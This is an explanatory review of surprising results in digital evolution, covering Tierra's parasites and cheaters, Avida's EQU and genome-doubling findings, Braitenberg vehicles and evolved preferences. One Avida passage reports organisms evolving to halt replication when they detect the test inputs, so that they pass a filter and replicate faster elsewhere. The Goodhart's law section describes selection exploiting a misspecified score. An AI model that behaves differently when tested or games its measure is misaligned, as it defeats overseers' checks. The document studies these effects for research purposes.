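# Unanticipated behaviours and designs produced by evolution in artificial agents

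## How evolution is run in a computer, and what counts as unanticipated

An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly copies candidates, varies the copies at random and keeps some of them. The candidates may be computer programs, electronic circuits, the bodies of simulated animals or the small neural networks that control them. Researchers have used these algorithms since the 1950s, both to study evolution under controlled conditions and to obtain designs that nobody knows how to produce by hand. In both uses, the results have often differed from what the programmers expected. The cause may be selection itself, the random material from which a run starts, the rule that measures success, or the observer's limited foresight, and telling these apart requires some knowledge of how the algorithms work.

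### The loop

In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that evolution occurs wherever there is replication, variation and a difference in fitness, whatever the medium. In a computer, replication means copying a genome, the stored description of a candidate, such as a list of numbers or a program. Variation comes from mutation, a small random change to the copy, and often from crossover, which combines parts of two parents' genomes into a new one. Selection then determines which genomes go into the next round.

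In a simple run, the computer might start with a population of 100 random genomes and score each one with a fitness function, a rule the experimenter has written. It then draws two genomes at random, takes the one with the higher score as a parent, and stores a mutated copy of it. After 100 such draws, the copies replace the old population. This completes one generation, and the scoring starts again.

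Small advantages spread fast under this scheme. If a share p of a large population carries a variant that scores higher than everything else, a draw of two genomes misses the variant with probability (1 − p)². Without mutation, the variant's share in the next generation is therefore 1 − (1 − p)², or 2p − p². A variant that starts at 1 per cent reaches about 15 per cent after four generations, 72 per cent after seven and 92 per cent after eight.

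Chance still matters, especially when a variant is rare. If only one genome in 100 carries the improvement, the probability that all 200 random picks in that generation miss it is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent, and the improvement is then lost. When two variants score equally well, only chance changes their shares of the population. This process, called neutral drift, can eventually spread a trait through a whole population even if it never helped any of its carriers, so the fact that every evolved agent shares a trait does not prove that selection favoured it.

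### Selection with and without a fitness function

Lehman and colleagues compare using a fitness function to breeding the fastest horses. An experimenter who wants a walking robot might score each controller by how far the robot travels before it falls, and copy the controllers that took it farthest. The score is a proxy for the goal, and it leaves out everything else the experimenter knows about walking, such as the use of legs.

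In the other mode of selection, agents in a simulated world compete for a limited supply of something they need to copy themselves, such as food, processor time or memory to write a genome in. Those that get enough leave descendants and the rest vanish, without any score being assigned. Channon and Damper, in *Perpetuating evolutionary emergence*, trace the distinction to Norman Packard, who in 1989 wrote of "extrinsic" adaptation, under a specified fitness function, and "intrinsic" adaptation, which results from the dynamics of the system itself.

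Channon and Damper favour the intrinsic mode. They argue that a fitness function can select only for what it specifies, so anything else that appears must come from the system's own dynamics. This is more true of what agents achieve than of how they achieve it. A fitness function that rewards distance does not specify how an agent should move, so many new ways of moving can appear while the score stays the same. Channon and Damper make a stronger case that fitness functions are hard to write. They cite Zaera, Cliff and Bruten, who tried and failed in 1996 to evolve schooling in simulated fish, and concluded that a good fitness function can be at least as hard to write as a good controller.

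The two modes also overlap in practice. Tierra, Thomas Ray's world of self-copying programs, has no stated target, yet Channon and Damper find some artificial selection in it, because the system deletes the oldest programs and is biased against those that generate errors. They describe the energy accounting in PolyWorld, another simulated world, as an implicit fitness function. Even without writing a fitness function, the experimenter sets how much energy agents use to move, eat and reproduce, which affects which agents leave descendants.

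### Crossover on program trees

In genetic programming the genomes are themselves computer programs, usually in the form of trees. Each inner node of the tree is an operation, and each leaf is a variable or a constant. The expressions x·x + 1 and 2·x − 3 look like this, with one possible child on the right:

```
   parent A         parent B          child

      +                −                +
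     / \              / \              / \
    ·   1            ·   3            ·   1
   / \              / \              / \
  x   x            2   x            2   x
```

Crossover picks one node at random in each parent. In a copy of parent A, it replaces the branch starting at that node with a copy of the chosen branch from parent B. Here 2·x replaces x·x, and the child is 2·x + 1. Some versions also keep a second child, made by putting A's branch into a copy of B, which here gives x·x − 3.

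The same two parents can produce quite different children, because each tree has five nodes and so there are 25 pairs of cutting points. At x = 4, parent A has the value 17 and parent B has the value 5.

| Branch removed from A | Branch inserted from B | Child | Value at x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x·x | 2·x | 2·x + 1 | 9 |
| 1 | 2·x | x·x + 2·x | 24 |
| the left x | all of 2·x − 3 | (2·x − 3)·x + 1 | 21 |

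If the fitness function rewards closeness to a set of data points that lie on the line 2·x + 1, the child in the first row fits them perfectly, although neither parent does. But Lehman and colleagues note that in early populations, a mutation or an exchange of parts greatly reduces fitness on average, and only occasionally produces an improvement that selection can keep.

Because crossover can put any branch in any position, the programming language must accept every combination. Division is a problem because a branch used as a divisor will sooner or later equal zero. A common remedy is a "protected" division that returns 1 whenever the divisor is zero. With this rule, x divided by x equals 1 for every x, including zero, so a program can contain the constant 1 even if nobody supplied it. Evolution can use such conventions whether or not the experimenter considered their effects.

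### Neural controllers and random weights

Many of the agents in this literature carry a neural controller, a small neural network that turns sensor readings into actions. In the simplest case each action is a weighted sum. With sensor readings s₁ and s₂, the output is

output = f(w₁·s₁ + w₂·s₂ + b)

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights, or connection strengths, b is a constant, and f is a function that keeps the result within a fixed range. Larger networks feed such outputs into further sums, and some feed them back into the network at the next moment, which gives the agent a rudimentary memory. The genome can simply be the list of weights. Researchers speak of neuroevolution when an evolutionary algorithm sets a network's weights or structure.

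One example is a robot with two wheels and two light sensors. Lehman and colleagues describe a wiring from Valentino Braitenberg's book *Vehicles* in which the left sensor drives the right wheel and the right sensor drives the left wheel. If a lamp is to the robot's left, the left sensor might read 0.9 and the right one 0.3. With the two crossed weights set to 1 and the other two set to 0, the right wheel turns at 0.9 and the left at 0.3, so the robot turns left, towards the lamp. This approach results from the combination of the weights, the body and the lamp's position, although none of the four weights represents a lamp or an approach.

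Random weight initialisation means that the experimenter sets the connection strengths to random values before any selection or learning. The resulting agents are untrained but still act. In the lamp example, suppose that the four weights are drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, with no constants and no limiting function. A geometric calculation then shows that a random robot has about a 15 per cent chance of turning towards the lamp both when it is on the left and when it is in the mirror-image position on the right. Some robots therefore have the right response before the first generation, and selection only needs to copy it.

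A preference here is a stable tendency to approach or take one kind of object rather than another when both are available, whether or not the agent feels anything. If agents can also change their weights during their lifetimes, a preference may come more from learning than from selection. Channon and Damper raise this objection to PolyWorld, and they left lifetime learning out of their own system to avoid it.

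### What counts as unanticipated

Lehman and colleagues define surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from expectation, whether the expectation comes from intuition, past experience or a theoretical model. "Unanticipated" has the same meaning here, so whether an outcome counts depends on what the experimenter expected at the time. An unanticipated behaviour may be easy to explain a day later, and Lehman and colleagues warn of hindsight bias, the tendency to overrate how predictable a known result was. They consider experimenters well placed to report their own surprise, which is reasonable for the feeling itself. But unless the experimenter wrote the expectation down before the run, readers have only a later account of it.

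Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, use a different test, which they developed with Mathieu Capcarrère to decide when a system should be called "emergent". The designer describes local interactions in one language, for example sensor readings and motor commands. The observer, who knows the design fully, describes the running system in another, for example obstacle avoidance or wall-following. The behaviour counts as surprising if the causal link between the two descriptions is not obvious to the observer. Ronald and Sipper add that the fitness function usually belongs to the language of observation. The experimenter therefore specifies a behaviour, while mutation alters weights and instructions.

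This test allows for degrees of surprise. A mail cart that follows a painted line causes none. An evolved cleaning robot causes what Ronald and Sipper call "unsurprising surprise", because its makers expected it to work but cannot fully explain how it does. Ronald and Sipper reserve "surprising surprise" for complete astonishment. The cleaning robot's success therefore counts as a surprise on their test, but it is not unanticipated in the sense of Lehman and colleagues, because its makers expected it.

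### Why the experimenter has to run it

People can know every instruction of an algorithm and still be unable to foresee what it will produce, even if its rules are deterministic. Random numbers are not the main obstacle, because a computer normally generates them by a fixed rule from a starting value, and a run that starts from the same value can repeat exactly.

*Explaining Emergence* (Zwirn, 2023) gives the example of Langton's ant, a marker that moves over a grid of black and white squares. The ant turns right on a black square and left on a white one, then flips the square's colour and steps forward. For about 10,000 steps its path looks random. It then builds a straight track by repeating a pattern of 104 steps forever. According to Zwirn, we know this only from observation, and a mathematician who had never seen the ant move could not have predicted where it would go.

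Zwirn calls the general phenomenon computational irreducibility, meaning that the state at step n cannot be found without computing the earlier steps, or something close to them. He acknowledges that nobody has yet proved that functions meeting his formal definition exist. A related limit is undecidability. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to the number of their living neighbours, no algorithm can determine for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out, though many individual patterns are easy to predict.

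Researchers disagree about how much of this depends on the observer. According to *Emergence in artificial life* (2021), weak emergence requires only computational irreducibility, and under this definition even an ideal calculator "would still need to simulate". *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* (2021) accepts that claim only if the formal theories available to the observer are restricted. Zwirn considers the lack of a shortcut objective but the astonishment subjective, since a being that could follow thousands of steps in its head would be less astonished.

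An evolutionary run also proceeds step by step, since the mutants of one generation depend on which genomes survived the last. But irreducibility does not explain every surprise. An experimenter who cannot predict which genome will win may still, with enough patience, be able to notice that the fitness function rewards something undesirable. Lehman and colleagues concede that many of their cases make sense after the fact, so some of those surprises are better described as oversights.

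### Four kinds of surprise, and Goodhart's law

From first-hand accounts by practitioners, Lehman and colleagues distinguish four kinds of surprise:

- Misspecified fitness: candidates score highly without doing what the author of the fitness function wanted.
- Exploited bugs: candidates profit from an error in software or hardware that the experimenter did not know about.
- Valid solutions beyond expectation: candidates solve the intended problem in a way that the experimenter had not considered or had thought impossible.
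- Convergence with biology: candidates come to resemble something in nature, although the medium and the conditions are very different.

Misspecified fitness is a fault in the scoring rule itself, while an exploited bug is a fault in the simulator or the evaluator, the code that runs a candidate and computes its score. The distinction is slight, and it makes no difference to the evolutionary loop, because only the resulting score affects which genomes the loop copies.

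Lehman and colleagues connect misspecified fitness with Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once policy-makers use them for control. The law is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In a simple model of one way this happens, the score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both following a bell curve of the same width. A candidate that scores three points above the average is then, on average, only one and a half points better in quality, and the rest is error. Selecting for the score therefore also selects for the error. A loophole is worse, because it can let the score keep rising with no improvement in quality. Among people, the law usually describes someone gaming a target on purpose, but an evolutionary algorithm can exploit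 a target without any intention, because it copies genomes that happen to score well.

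## Programs that copy themselves, from 1953 to Avida

Patterns and programs that copy themselves can evolve without a fitness function. The mathematical biologist Nils Aall Barricelli created an early world of such patterns in 1953, on the computer that John von Neumann had built at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The historian Dyson recounts in *Barricelli's Universe* that on the evening of 3 March, Barricelli filled the machine's 5K of memory with random numbers taken from a shuffled deck of cards.

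Barricelli's organisms were patterns of whole numbers in a row of cells. At each step, a number n placed a copy of itself n cells to the right, or to the left if n was negative, so a 2 in cell 10 reached cell 12. A number on its own could only move. It multiplied when it met other numbers, whose values determined where its further copies went. A separate rule applied when two different numbers landed in the same cell. The numbers therefore depended on one another to reproduce, which suited Barricelli's aim of studying the role of symbiosis in the origin of life. Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026), who revisited his experiments, class these worlds as one-dimensional cellular automata, rows of cells that all change by the same rule.

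According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Nils A. Barricelli*, new species, parasites and predators arose spontaneously in Barricelli's runs. A parasite here is a pattern of numbers that multiplies only with the help of another pattern's numbers. Barricelli also saw dominant species stay the same for many generations and then suddenly give way to different ones. These biological terms are an observer's descriptions of rows of numbers. In *Numerical Testing of Evolution Theories*, Barricelli cautions that the patterns are not living in the usual sense, although he thought that they and living things belong to the same wider class.

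### Tierra

Barricelli's patterns were copied by a rule outside them, but the organisms in Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray got running in 1990, carry the instructions for copying themselves in their genomes. Each organism is a program in machine code, the elementary instructions that a processor executes directly. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes a block of memory with room for 60,000 instructions, in which every organism has its own simulated processor. The processors take turns, each executing a few instructions at a time.

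A run starts with one program of 80 instructions, which Ray wrote to debug the simulator. This ancestor locates its own beginning and end, subtracts the two positions to get its length, reserves a block of memory that long, copies itself there one instruction at a time, and gives the copy a processor. It executes 839 instructions to replicate for the first time. After about 400,000 instructions, about 375 organisms and their unfinished offspring fill 80 per cent of the memory, and from then on the system has to remove organisms to make room.

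Tierra's reaper, the routine that kills organisms, removes them from the top of a queue that newborns join at the bottom. An organism moves up one place when it executes an instruction that produces an error, and down one place when it correctly executes either of two difficult instructions. Old and error-prone programs therefore tend to die first.

The system deliberately introduces errors to create variation. While an organism copies itself, the system flips a random bit about once in every 1,000 to 2,500 copied instructions, or once in every 12 to 31 copies of the ancestor. It also flips bits anywhere in memory at a lower rate, and occasionally makes an instruction give a slightly wrong result, such as adding two instead of one.

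### How a short program could run its neighbour's code

In ordinary machine code, a jump instruction contains the numerical address in memory where execution should continue. Ray thought such languages too brittle for evolution, since almost any random change breaks the program. His own language has only 32 instructions and no numerical addresses. A jump is followed by a short template, a pattern of 0s and 1s, and the system searches outwards in memory for the nearest complementary pattern. A jump with the template 0001 continues at the nearest 1110. Ray took the idea from molecules in a cell, which come together because their surfaces match.

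Tierra prevents organisms from writing to one another's memory but lets them read and execute what is there. A jump that finds no matching pattern in its own organism's program can therefore land in a neighbour's, provided the match lies within the search limit, usually 200 to 400 instructions.

The ancestor marks its beginning with 1111, its copying code with 1100 and its end with 1110. Ray traced one parasite to a single flipped bit in the middle marker:

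```
ancestor (80 instructions)
  1111 ..... 1100 [copying code] ..... 1110
  start                                end

the same program with one bit changed
  1111 ..... 1110 [copying code] ..... 1110
  start      taken as the end

its offspring (45 instructions)
  1111 ..... 1110
```

An organism born with this mutation calculates its length as 45 and passes on only its first 45 instructions, without the copying code. The offspring still contains the call that searches for the pattern 1100. On its own, it cannot find that pattern and cannot reproduce. Near an ancestor, the search ends at the ancestor's copying code, and the offspring's processor executes that code. The processor still holds the offspring's position and length, so it makes another 45-instruction program.

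The parasite does not harm its host directly, but it competes with the host for space and has the advantage of copying only 45 instructions instead of 80. It loses this advantage when hosts become scarce, because its calls fail and each failure counts as an error, which moves it to the top of the removal queue. The hosts then recover, and the two populations rise and fall in cycles like those of predators and prey. Parasites usually appeared within the first few million executed instructions.

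### From immunity to cheating

Longer runs produced further adaptations, which Ray reconstructed in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* by testing saved genomes against each other. Programs of 79 instructions dominated some runs for long periods, during which parasites kept appearing but failed to spread. When Ray put the 45-instruction parasite between two programs of one 79-instruction type, it reproduced a little and then died out. A parasite of 51 instructions later overcame this immunity and coexisted with the same host. Ray tested 14 other parasites of that length, and none could invade.

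Ray also found programs that exploit parasites. He called them hyper-parasites. When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying code, control passes into the hyper-parasite's own reproduction loop instead of returning to the parasite. The loop measures the hyper-parasite again and stores its position and length in the parasite's processor, which makes copies of the hyper-parasite from then on. The example that Ray analysed differs from the ancestor by 19 instructions and can also reproduce alone. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction.

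Ray observed what he called sociality in the communities that remained, which consisted of close relatives. A program of 61 instructions jumps back to a pattern at the end of a genome instead of the beginning. This works only if a similar program lies directly before it in memory. The jump then lands in the neighbour's tail, and execution runs off the end of the neighbour into the beginning of the program that made the jump. Ray suggests that selection favoured this arrangement because it allows genomes 24 per cent shorter than the ancestor's. But the arrangement leaves a gap between neighbours. Programs of only 27 instructions, which Ray called cheaters, could lie in that gap, capture the processor as it passed and use it to copy themselves.

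The whole sequence took about a billion executed instructions. In a separate run of 15 billion, Ray found a program that did the copying step three times in each pass through its loop, so it needed only a third as many end tests and jumps. Programmers use the same technique, called loop unrolling, to make code faster. According to Lehman and colleagues, Ray had expected to spend perhaps years adjusting Tierra before anything interesting happened, but it produced complex ecologies the first time it ran without crashing.

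Observers call some of the programs "parasites" and "cheaters", although the system was designed only in terms of jumps, templates and registers. Thinking in these ecological terms led Ray to effects he could measure. With mutation switched off, he ran a community of 20 self-copying programs of different lengths for 30 million instructions, and eight lengths survived. When he repeated the run with one type of parasite added, 16 survived, counting the parasite. Ecologists know of similar cases in which one species keeps many others from being crowded out.

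### Avida and the EQU experiment

Avida, a later platform, also holds self-copying programs that mutate and compete, but its organisms can gain extra processor time by performing calculations. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida to test Darwin's idea that complex organs evolve through many intermediate stages, which may have served other purposes.

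Each organism has a circular genome, written in a language of 26 instructions, and occupies one of 3,600 cells in a grid. It receives 32-bit numbers from its surroundings and can output others. If an output is the correct result of one of nine logic functions applied to its inputs, the organism's program runs faster from then on. The only logic instruction is nand, which yields 0 where both inputs have a 1 and yields 1 everywhere else, so the inputs 1100 and 1010 produce 0111. All other functions require several instructions in the right combination.

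The hardest of the nine is EQU, short for "equals", whose output has a 1 wherever the two inputs agree, so 1100 and 1010 give 1001. EQU needs at least five nand operations, and the shortest program for it that the researchers could write by hand has 19 instructions. They set the reward at a factor of 2 for the two simplest functions and doubled it for each additional nand operation, up to 32 for EQU. Rewards for different functions multiply, so an organism that performs all nine runs about 33 million times faster than one with an equally long genome that performs none. Avida's organisms copy themselves as Tierra's do, but these rewards largely serve as a fitness function.

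Fifty populations started under identical conditions, each with 3,600 copies of an ancestor that had 50 instructions. Fifteen of those instructions served replication and the other 35 did nothing. The ancestor could not perform any logic function, and no single mutation could give it one. After the equivalent of nearly 16,000 ancestral generations, 23 of the 50 populations had evolved the logic function EQU.

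The solutions differed widely. To find out how many instructions each relied on, the researchers replaced the instructions one at a time with blanks and checked whether EQU still worked. The counts ranged from 17 to 43, with a median of 28. These are minimum estimates, because when two pieces of code can each do the same job, blanking either one does no damage and neither is counted. The genome of the organism with 17 was partly redundant in this way, so it did not necessarily use fewer instructions than the 19-instruction program written by hand.

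### Harmful steps on the way

Because Avida records every birth, the researchers could follow one successful lineage mutation by mutation. EQU appeared at the lineage's 111th genetic change. Of those 111 changes, 45 raised fitness, 48 were neutral and 18 were harmful. Most of the harmful ones reduced fitness by less than 3 per cent and may have spread only because a useful mutation soon followed in the same genome.

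Two of them, however, cut fitness by more than half. One damaged replication, and the next mutation in the lineage repaired the harm. The other destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND, one of the simplest rewarded functions, and only two individuals ever carried that genome. The next mutation in the lineage produced EQU. To test whether this was luck, the researchers reversed the harmful mutation in the first genome that performed EQU. That genome could then no longer perform EQU, which showed that the mutation was necessary for the function there.

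In five of the 23 populations, the mutation immediately before EQU was harmful, and in three of those five, reversing it destroyed EQU. A population can therefore reach a complex function through a temporary loss of fitness, although in most of these populations the mutation just before EQU was not harmful.

The researchers then changed the rewards and kept everything else the same:

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
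|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46 per cent) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler functions | 360 | 124 (34 per cent) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

No single simpler function, or pair of them, was necessary for EQU to evolve. But EQU never evolved when no simpler functions were rewarded, even though those populations tried more genomes, about 21.5 million on average against 12.2 million in populations with those rewards. Both figures are a negligible share of the roughly 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible genomes of 50 instructions, so a population had almost no chance of finding EQU by accident without selection for intermediate steps. When all nine functions were rewarded, selection preserved code for the simpler ones, and mutation could put that code to new use. In the lineage that the researchers followed closely, 22 of the 35 instructions needed for EQU were also needed for simpler functions.

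### Organisms that stopped replicating in the test

Lehman and colleagues describe a less welcome result that Charles Ofria, one of the researchers behind the EQU study, got while studying high mutation rates. At these rates, an organism can benefit from performing tasks that speed up its replication or from having a genome that mutations damage less. Ofria wanted to study the second effect alone, so he tried to block every mutation that made an organism replicate faster.

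Ofria had the system pause whenever a mutation occurred and measure the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system deleted it; otherwise, the mutant stayed in the population. Replication rates remained level at first, as Ofria intended, but then began to rise.

He eventually found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the evolved programs stopped replicating when they received them. The programs therefore appeared not to replicate in the test, and the system let them through. Back in the normal environment, where the inputs were different, they replicated faster than their parents. Lehman and colleagues compare this to an animal playing dead in front of a predator. The filter deleted faster mutants unless their code happened to stop replicating on the test inputs, so those were the mutants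 that left fast descendants.

Ofria first tried to fix this by giving the test environment the same random distribution of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but replication rates kept rising. The organisms now used the randomness to perform the rewarded tasks only some of the time. A mutant that performed a task half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test by not performing it. Since the system tested organisms only when they mutated, exact copies of a mutant that passed were not tested again.

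The fix that worked was to track replication rates along each line of descent and remove, during the run, any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors. A lineage could then no longer avoid removal by replicating slowly in a single test and quickly afterwards.

The account gives no figures, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. It happened because Ofria wanted to stop improvement, but his procedure only removed organisms that showed an improvement during a brief test. Selection already favoured faster replication, and the test also favoured organisms that replicated slowly in the test and quickly elsewhere.

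### A copy loop that missed its stopping point

Peer reviewers of an Avida paper on genetic architecture and sexual reproduction noticed that some of its data fell into two separate groups. Lehman and colleagues report that the researchers traced this to an unexpected difference in genome length. Some populations had genomes close to the ancestor's 50 instructions, and others had genomes about twice as long. The researchers knew that a mutation could in theory duplicate a genome, but they did not know why the length had jumped so sharply.

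The cause was in the loop an organism uses to copy itself. In the hand-written ancestor, each pass through the loop copies one instruction and then tests whether it was the last one in the genome. If a mutation adds a second copy instruction to the loop, each pass copies two instructions before the test.

Testing for the end only after every second instruction makes no difference in a genome with an even number of instructions, because a test still follows the last one. But if an insertion lengthens the genome to 51 instructions, the loop tests after copying 50 and then not until it has copied 52. By then it has copied the last instruction and, since the genome is circular, the first one again, so the test does not detect the end and copying continues. On the second pass, the last instruction is the 102nd copied. Because 102 is even, a test follows it and the loop stops, leaving the offspring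 with exactly two copies of its parent's genome.

Neither change would have had this effect alone, and nobody had planned the combination. The extra length may not have been a handicap. In the EQU study, at least, organisms received basic processor time in proportion to genome length, which made up for the extra copying. The doubling differs from program bloat, the gradual build-up of useless code in genetic programming, because the whole addition arrived in one generation and consisted of working code.

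### The objection that the results were built in

A sceptic may argue that the designers built all these behaviours into their systems without noticing. Good evidence, some of it from Ray, supports part of this argument. He told his university's periodical, the University of Delaware Messenger, that Tierra succeeded because of its small instruction set and its template addressing. In his 1991 paper, he writes that the operating system and the instruction set together determine which interactions between individuals are possible, such as that between parasite and host. Because programs had open access to neighbouring code, flipping a single bit was enough to turn the ancestor into a parasite. Both Tierra and Avida also start from a hand-written program that can already copy itself, although researchers reported in 2024 that self-copying programs can arise from random code.

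Ray answers that the ecological interactions were "not programmed into the system". He gave the ancestor no ability except to copy itself, and his results come from the first instruction set he wrote, so he did not keep trying languages until one produced parasites. This is a fair defence against the suspicion that he arranged the outcome. He does not dispute that the language made the outcome easy to reach, and he says openly that he included special features to help evolution.

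But an instruction set only determines which programs are possible, and most of those never appear. Ray cut the ancestor by hand into two programs of 46 and 64 instructions. Neither could reproduce alone, but together they formed a stable partnership. His language therefore permits such mutual dependence, yet he knew of no run in which it had evolved. In the EQU experiment, all populations used the same 26 instructions and the same ancestor, so the instruction set cannot explain why EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations under one set of rewards and in none of 50 under another.

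A critic could also object to the rewards, which the experimenters chose as well as the instructions. Lenski and colleagues expect some readers to say that they "stacked the deck" by making the simpler functions useful. They reply that evolutionary theory requires simpler functions to be useful, and that their control confirms this. The reply answers Darwin's question, because it was never part of the theory that complex organs arise without useful intermediates. But it does not show how often such a graded series of rewards would occur in a world that nobody has arranged. The experiment also gives little support to the idea that evolution produces complex functions unprompted, since the researchers gave EQU the largest reward. They did not specify the route to EQU, however, and the routes varied from 51 to 721 genetic changes.

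The halted replication and the doubled genomes are different because neither was specified in any reward, and the first defeated the purpose of the experiment. Both came from code that people had written, namely a test with fixed inputs and a loop that checked for its end in one particular place. If "built in" means only that the code allowed these results, the objection is true, but it is also true of anything else a program does.

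## How random networks came to prefer some objects, 1984–2003

Unlike the programs in Tierra and Avida, which have no bodies and nothing to move towards, even very simple agents with sensors and motors can prefer one object to another. In *Vehicles*, his 1984 book of thought experiments, the cyberneticist Valentino Braitenberg describes a series of such agents, including the lamp-seeking robot with crossed wires. He points out that they contain only what their designer put there, but he expects observers to describe them in psychological language.

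### Fear and love in two wires

Small changes in the wiring reverse the robot's behaviour. With the lamp on its left, the left sensor again reads 0.9 and the right one 0.3. A connection can speed a wheel up, so that it turns at the value of the reading, or slow it down, so that it turns at 1 minus the reading. This gives four robots:

| Wiring | Left wheel | Right wheel | Movement | Braitenberg's description |
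|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each sensor speeds up the wheel on its own side | 0.9 | 0.3 | Turns away from the lamp | Fear |
| Each sensor speeds up the opposite wheel | 0.3 | 0.9 | Turns towards the lamp and accelerates | Aggression |
| Each sensor slows the wheel on its own side | 0.1 | 0.7 | Turns towards the lamp and slows down near it | Love |
| Each sensor slows the opposite wheel | 0.7 | 0.1 | Turns away and accelerates as it leaves | Exploring |

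Someone who saw only the first turn could not tell the "aggressive" robot from the "loving" one, because both turn left. Braitenberg called this difficulty the "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention". *Braitenberg Vehicles*, a programmer's introduction to his own simulator of the machines, explains the law as meaning that it is much harder to guess a structure from its behaviour than to build one that produces the behaviour.

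A more elaborate vehicle has several kinds of sensor, each with its own wiring. It approaches some sources and avoids others, so it seems to have values, although its designer only connected wires.

In Braitenberg's chapter on selection, the builder copies vehicles that are moving about on a table instead of designing new ones. He works so hastily that mistakes creep in, and he doesn't copy vehicles that have fallen off the edge. *Vehicles*, a reader's review on Slashdot, quotes Braitenberg's description of chance as "a source of intelligence that is much more powerful than any engineering mind". The table's edge also contributes by removing the failures. After enough rounds of copying, the vehicles have wiring that nobody deliberately put there, and anyone who wants to know why they avoid the edge has to work it out from the finished machines.

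### From random weights to a shared preference

Simple arithmetic shows how selection turns random differences in wiring into a preference shared by a whole population. Suppose each agent has one weight for each colour it can see. The agent approaches and eats objects of a colour if the weight is positive, and ignores them if it is negative. Red objects are food, and eating one adds 1 to the agent's score. Blue objects are poison, and eating one subtracts 1. Every agent meets one object of each colour during its life.

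The experimenter sets both weights at random, with positive and negative values equally likely. A quarter of the agents then approach red only and score +1, and a quarter approach blue only and score −1. The remaining half treat the colours alike, since they eat either everything or nothing, and score 0. If the number of offspring is proportional to the score plus 2, these groups reproduce in the ratio 3:1:2. Without mutation, a large population changes as follows:

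| Generation | Approach red only | Treat both alike | Approach blue only | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0 |
| 1 | 37.5% | 50% | 12.5% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% | 0.44 |
| 3 | 61.4% | 36.4% | 2.3% | 0.59 |

After n generations the share of agents that approach red only is 3ⁿ / (3ⁿ + 2·2ⁿ + 1), or about 97 per cent after ten.

A quarter of the agents preferred red from the start, just as some of the random robots already turned towards the lamp, and selection only made the preference common. These starting shares are easy to calculate for networks with one weight per colour, but researchers have had to estimate them by sampling for larger networks. The experimenter did not program the agents to approach red, but did decide that red objects were food, so the scoring determined the preference in advance even though the weights started out random. If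 the colours had swapped effects, selection would have produced a population that preferred blue.

### A liking that serves nothing

If we add a green object that has no effect on the score, and a third random weight for it, half the agents start out approaching green. Selection neither favours nor disfavours them, so in a very large population the share would stay at a half. In a population of 100, neutral drift shifts it by about five percentage points in a typical generation. From an even split, it takes about 140 generations on average for either all or none of the agents to approach green, and both outcomes are equally likely.

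Selection for red can also change the share of agents that approach green, because an agent inherits all three weights together. A starting population of 100 contains about 25 agents that approach red and ignore blue. If 16 of those 25 also happen to approach green, the share of agents that approach green tends towards 64 per cent as their descendants take over.

Repeating the run would distinguish the useful liking from the useless one. In 20 runs, the liking for red should become universal in nearly all, and the liking for green in about ten. The example assumes that approaching green doesn't reduce fitness. If agents had to travel to reach objects, a detour to green would take time and energy, so selection would work against the liking for green.

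### Inherited goals in Ackley and Littman's world

The weights in this example fix an agent's behaviour for life. In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1992), Ackley and Littman combined evolution with learning and let evolution set the goals of the learning. They wanted to know whether learning is possible when natural selection provides the only feedback.

The agents live on a grid with plants to eat, trees to shelter in, walls and carnivores. They die or reproduce according to their health and energy, not a fitness function. Health and energy change with what the agents eat, what they bump into and what attacks them.

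Each agent has two small neural networks. The action network turns sensor readings into movements. The agent inherits its starting weights, and learning changes them during its life. The evaluation network turns the sensor readings into a single number that rates the current situation. The agent inherits these weights too, but learning never changes them. After every step, the learning rule makes the last action more likely in similar situations if this number has risen since the previous step, and less likely if it has fallen.

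Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo rebuilt this world in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), with agents that can see four cells in each direction. For example, under their settings, a plant three cells to the north gives a signal of 0.67, and a step towards it raises the signal to 0.83. If an agent's inherited evaluation weight for this signal is +2, the step adds about 0.33 to the weighted sum, so the evaluation rises and the agent becomes more likely to go north when it sees a plant there. If the weight is −2, the same step lowers the evaluation, so the agent learns to avoid plants and tends to starve. Two agents with the same learning rule can therefore learn opposite preferences, depending on a weight that was random in the first generation.

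Ackley and Littman specified the learning rule and how plants and carnivores affected an agent, but not that an agent should value plants. That preference came from survival alone, whereas a score directly rewarded the preference for red in the colour example.

### Which populations survived

Ackley and Littman compared populations that had both learning and evolution with populations that had only one of them. They also ran two control groups, one in which the networks kept fixed random weights and one in which the agents moved at random. More populations survived to the end of the simulation with both learning and evolution than with either alone. According to Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo, learning alone also did better than evolution alone. They criticise the original paper for reporting neither the spread of the results nor any statistical test. The paper also omits many settings, including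 the learning rates, so nobody could repeat the experiment exactly.

Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo ran their version 4,000 times for each kind of population. Each trial ran until all agents were dead, up to a limit of 2,000 steps.

| Kind of population | Mean survival, in steps | Trials with survivors at step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 479 (12.0%) |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 347 (8.7%) |
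| Fixed random weights | 905 | 133 (3.3%) |
| Random movement | 864 | 132 (3.3%) |
| Evolution only | 837 | 92 (2.3%) |

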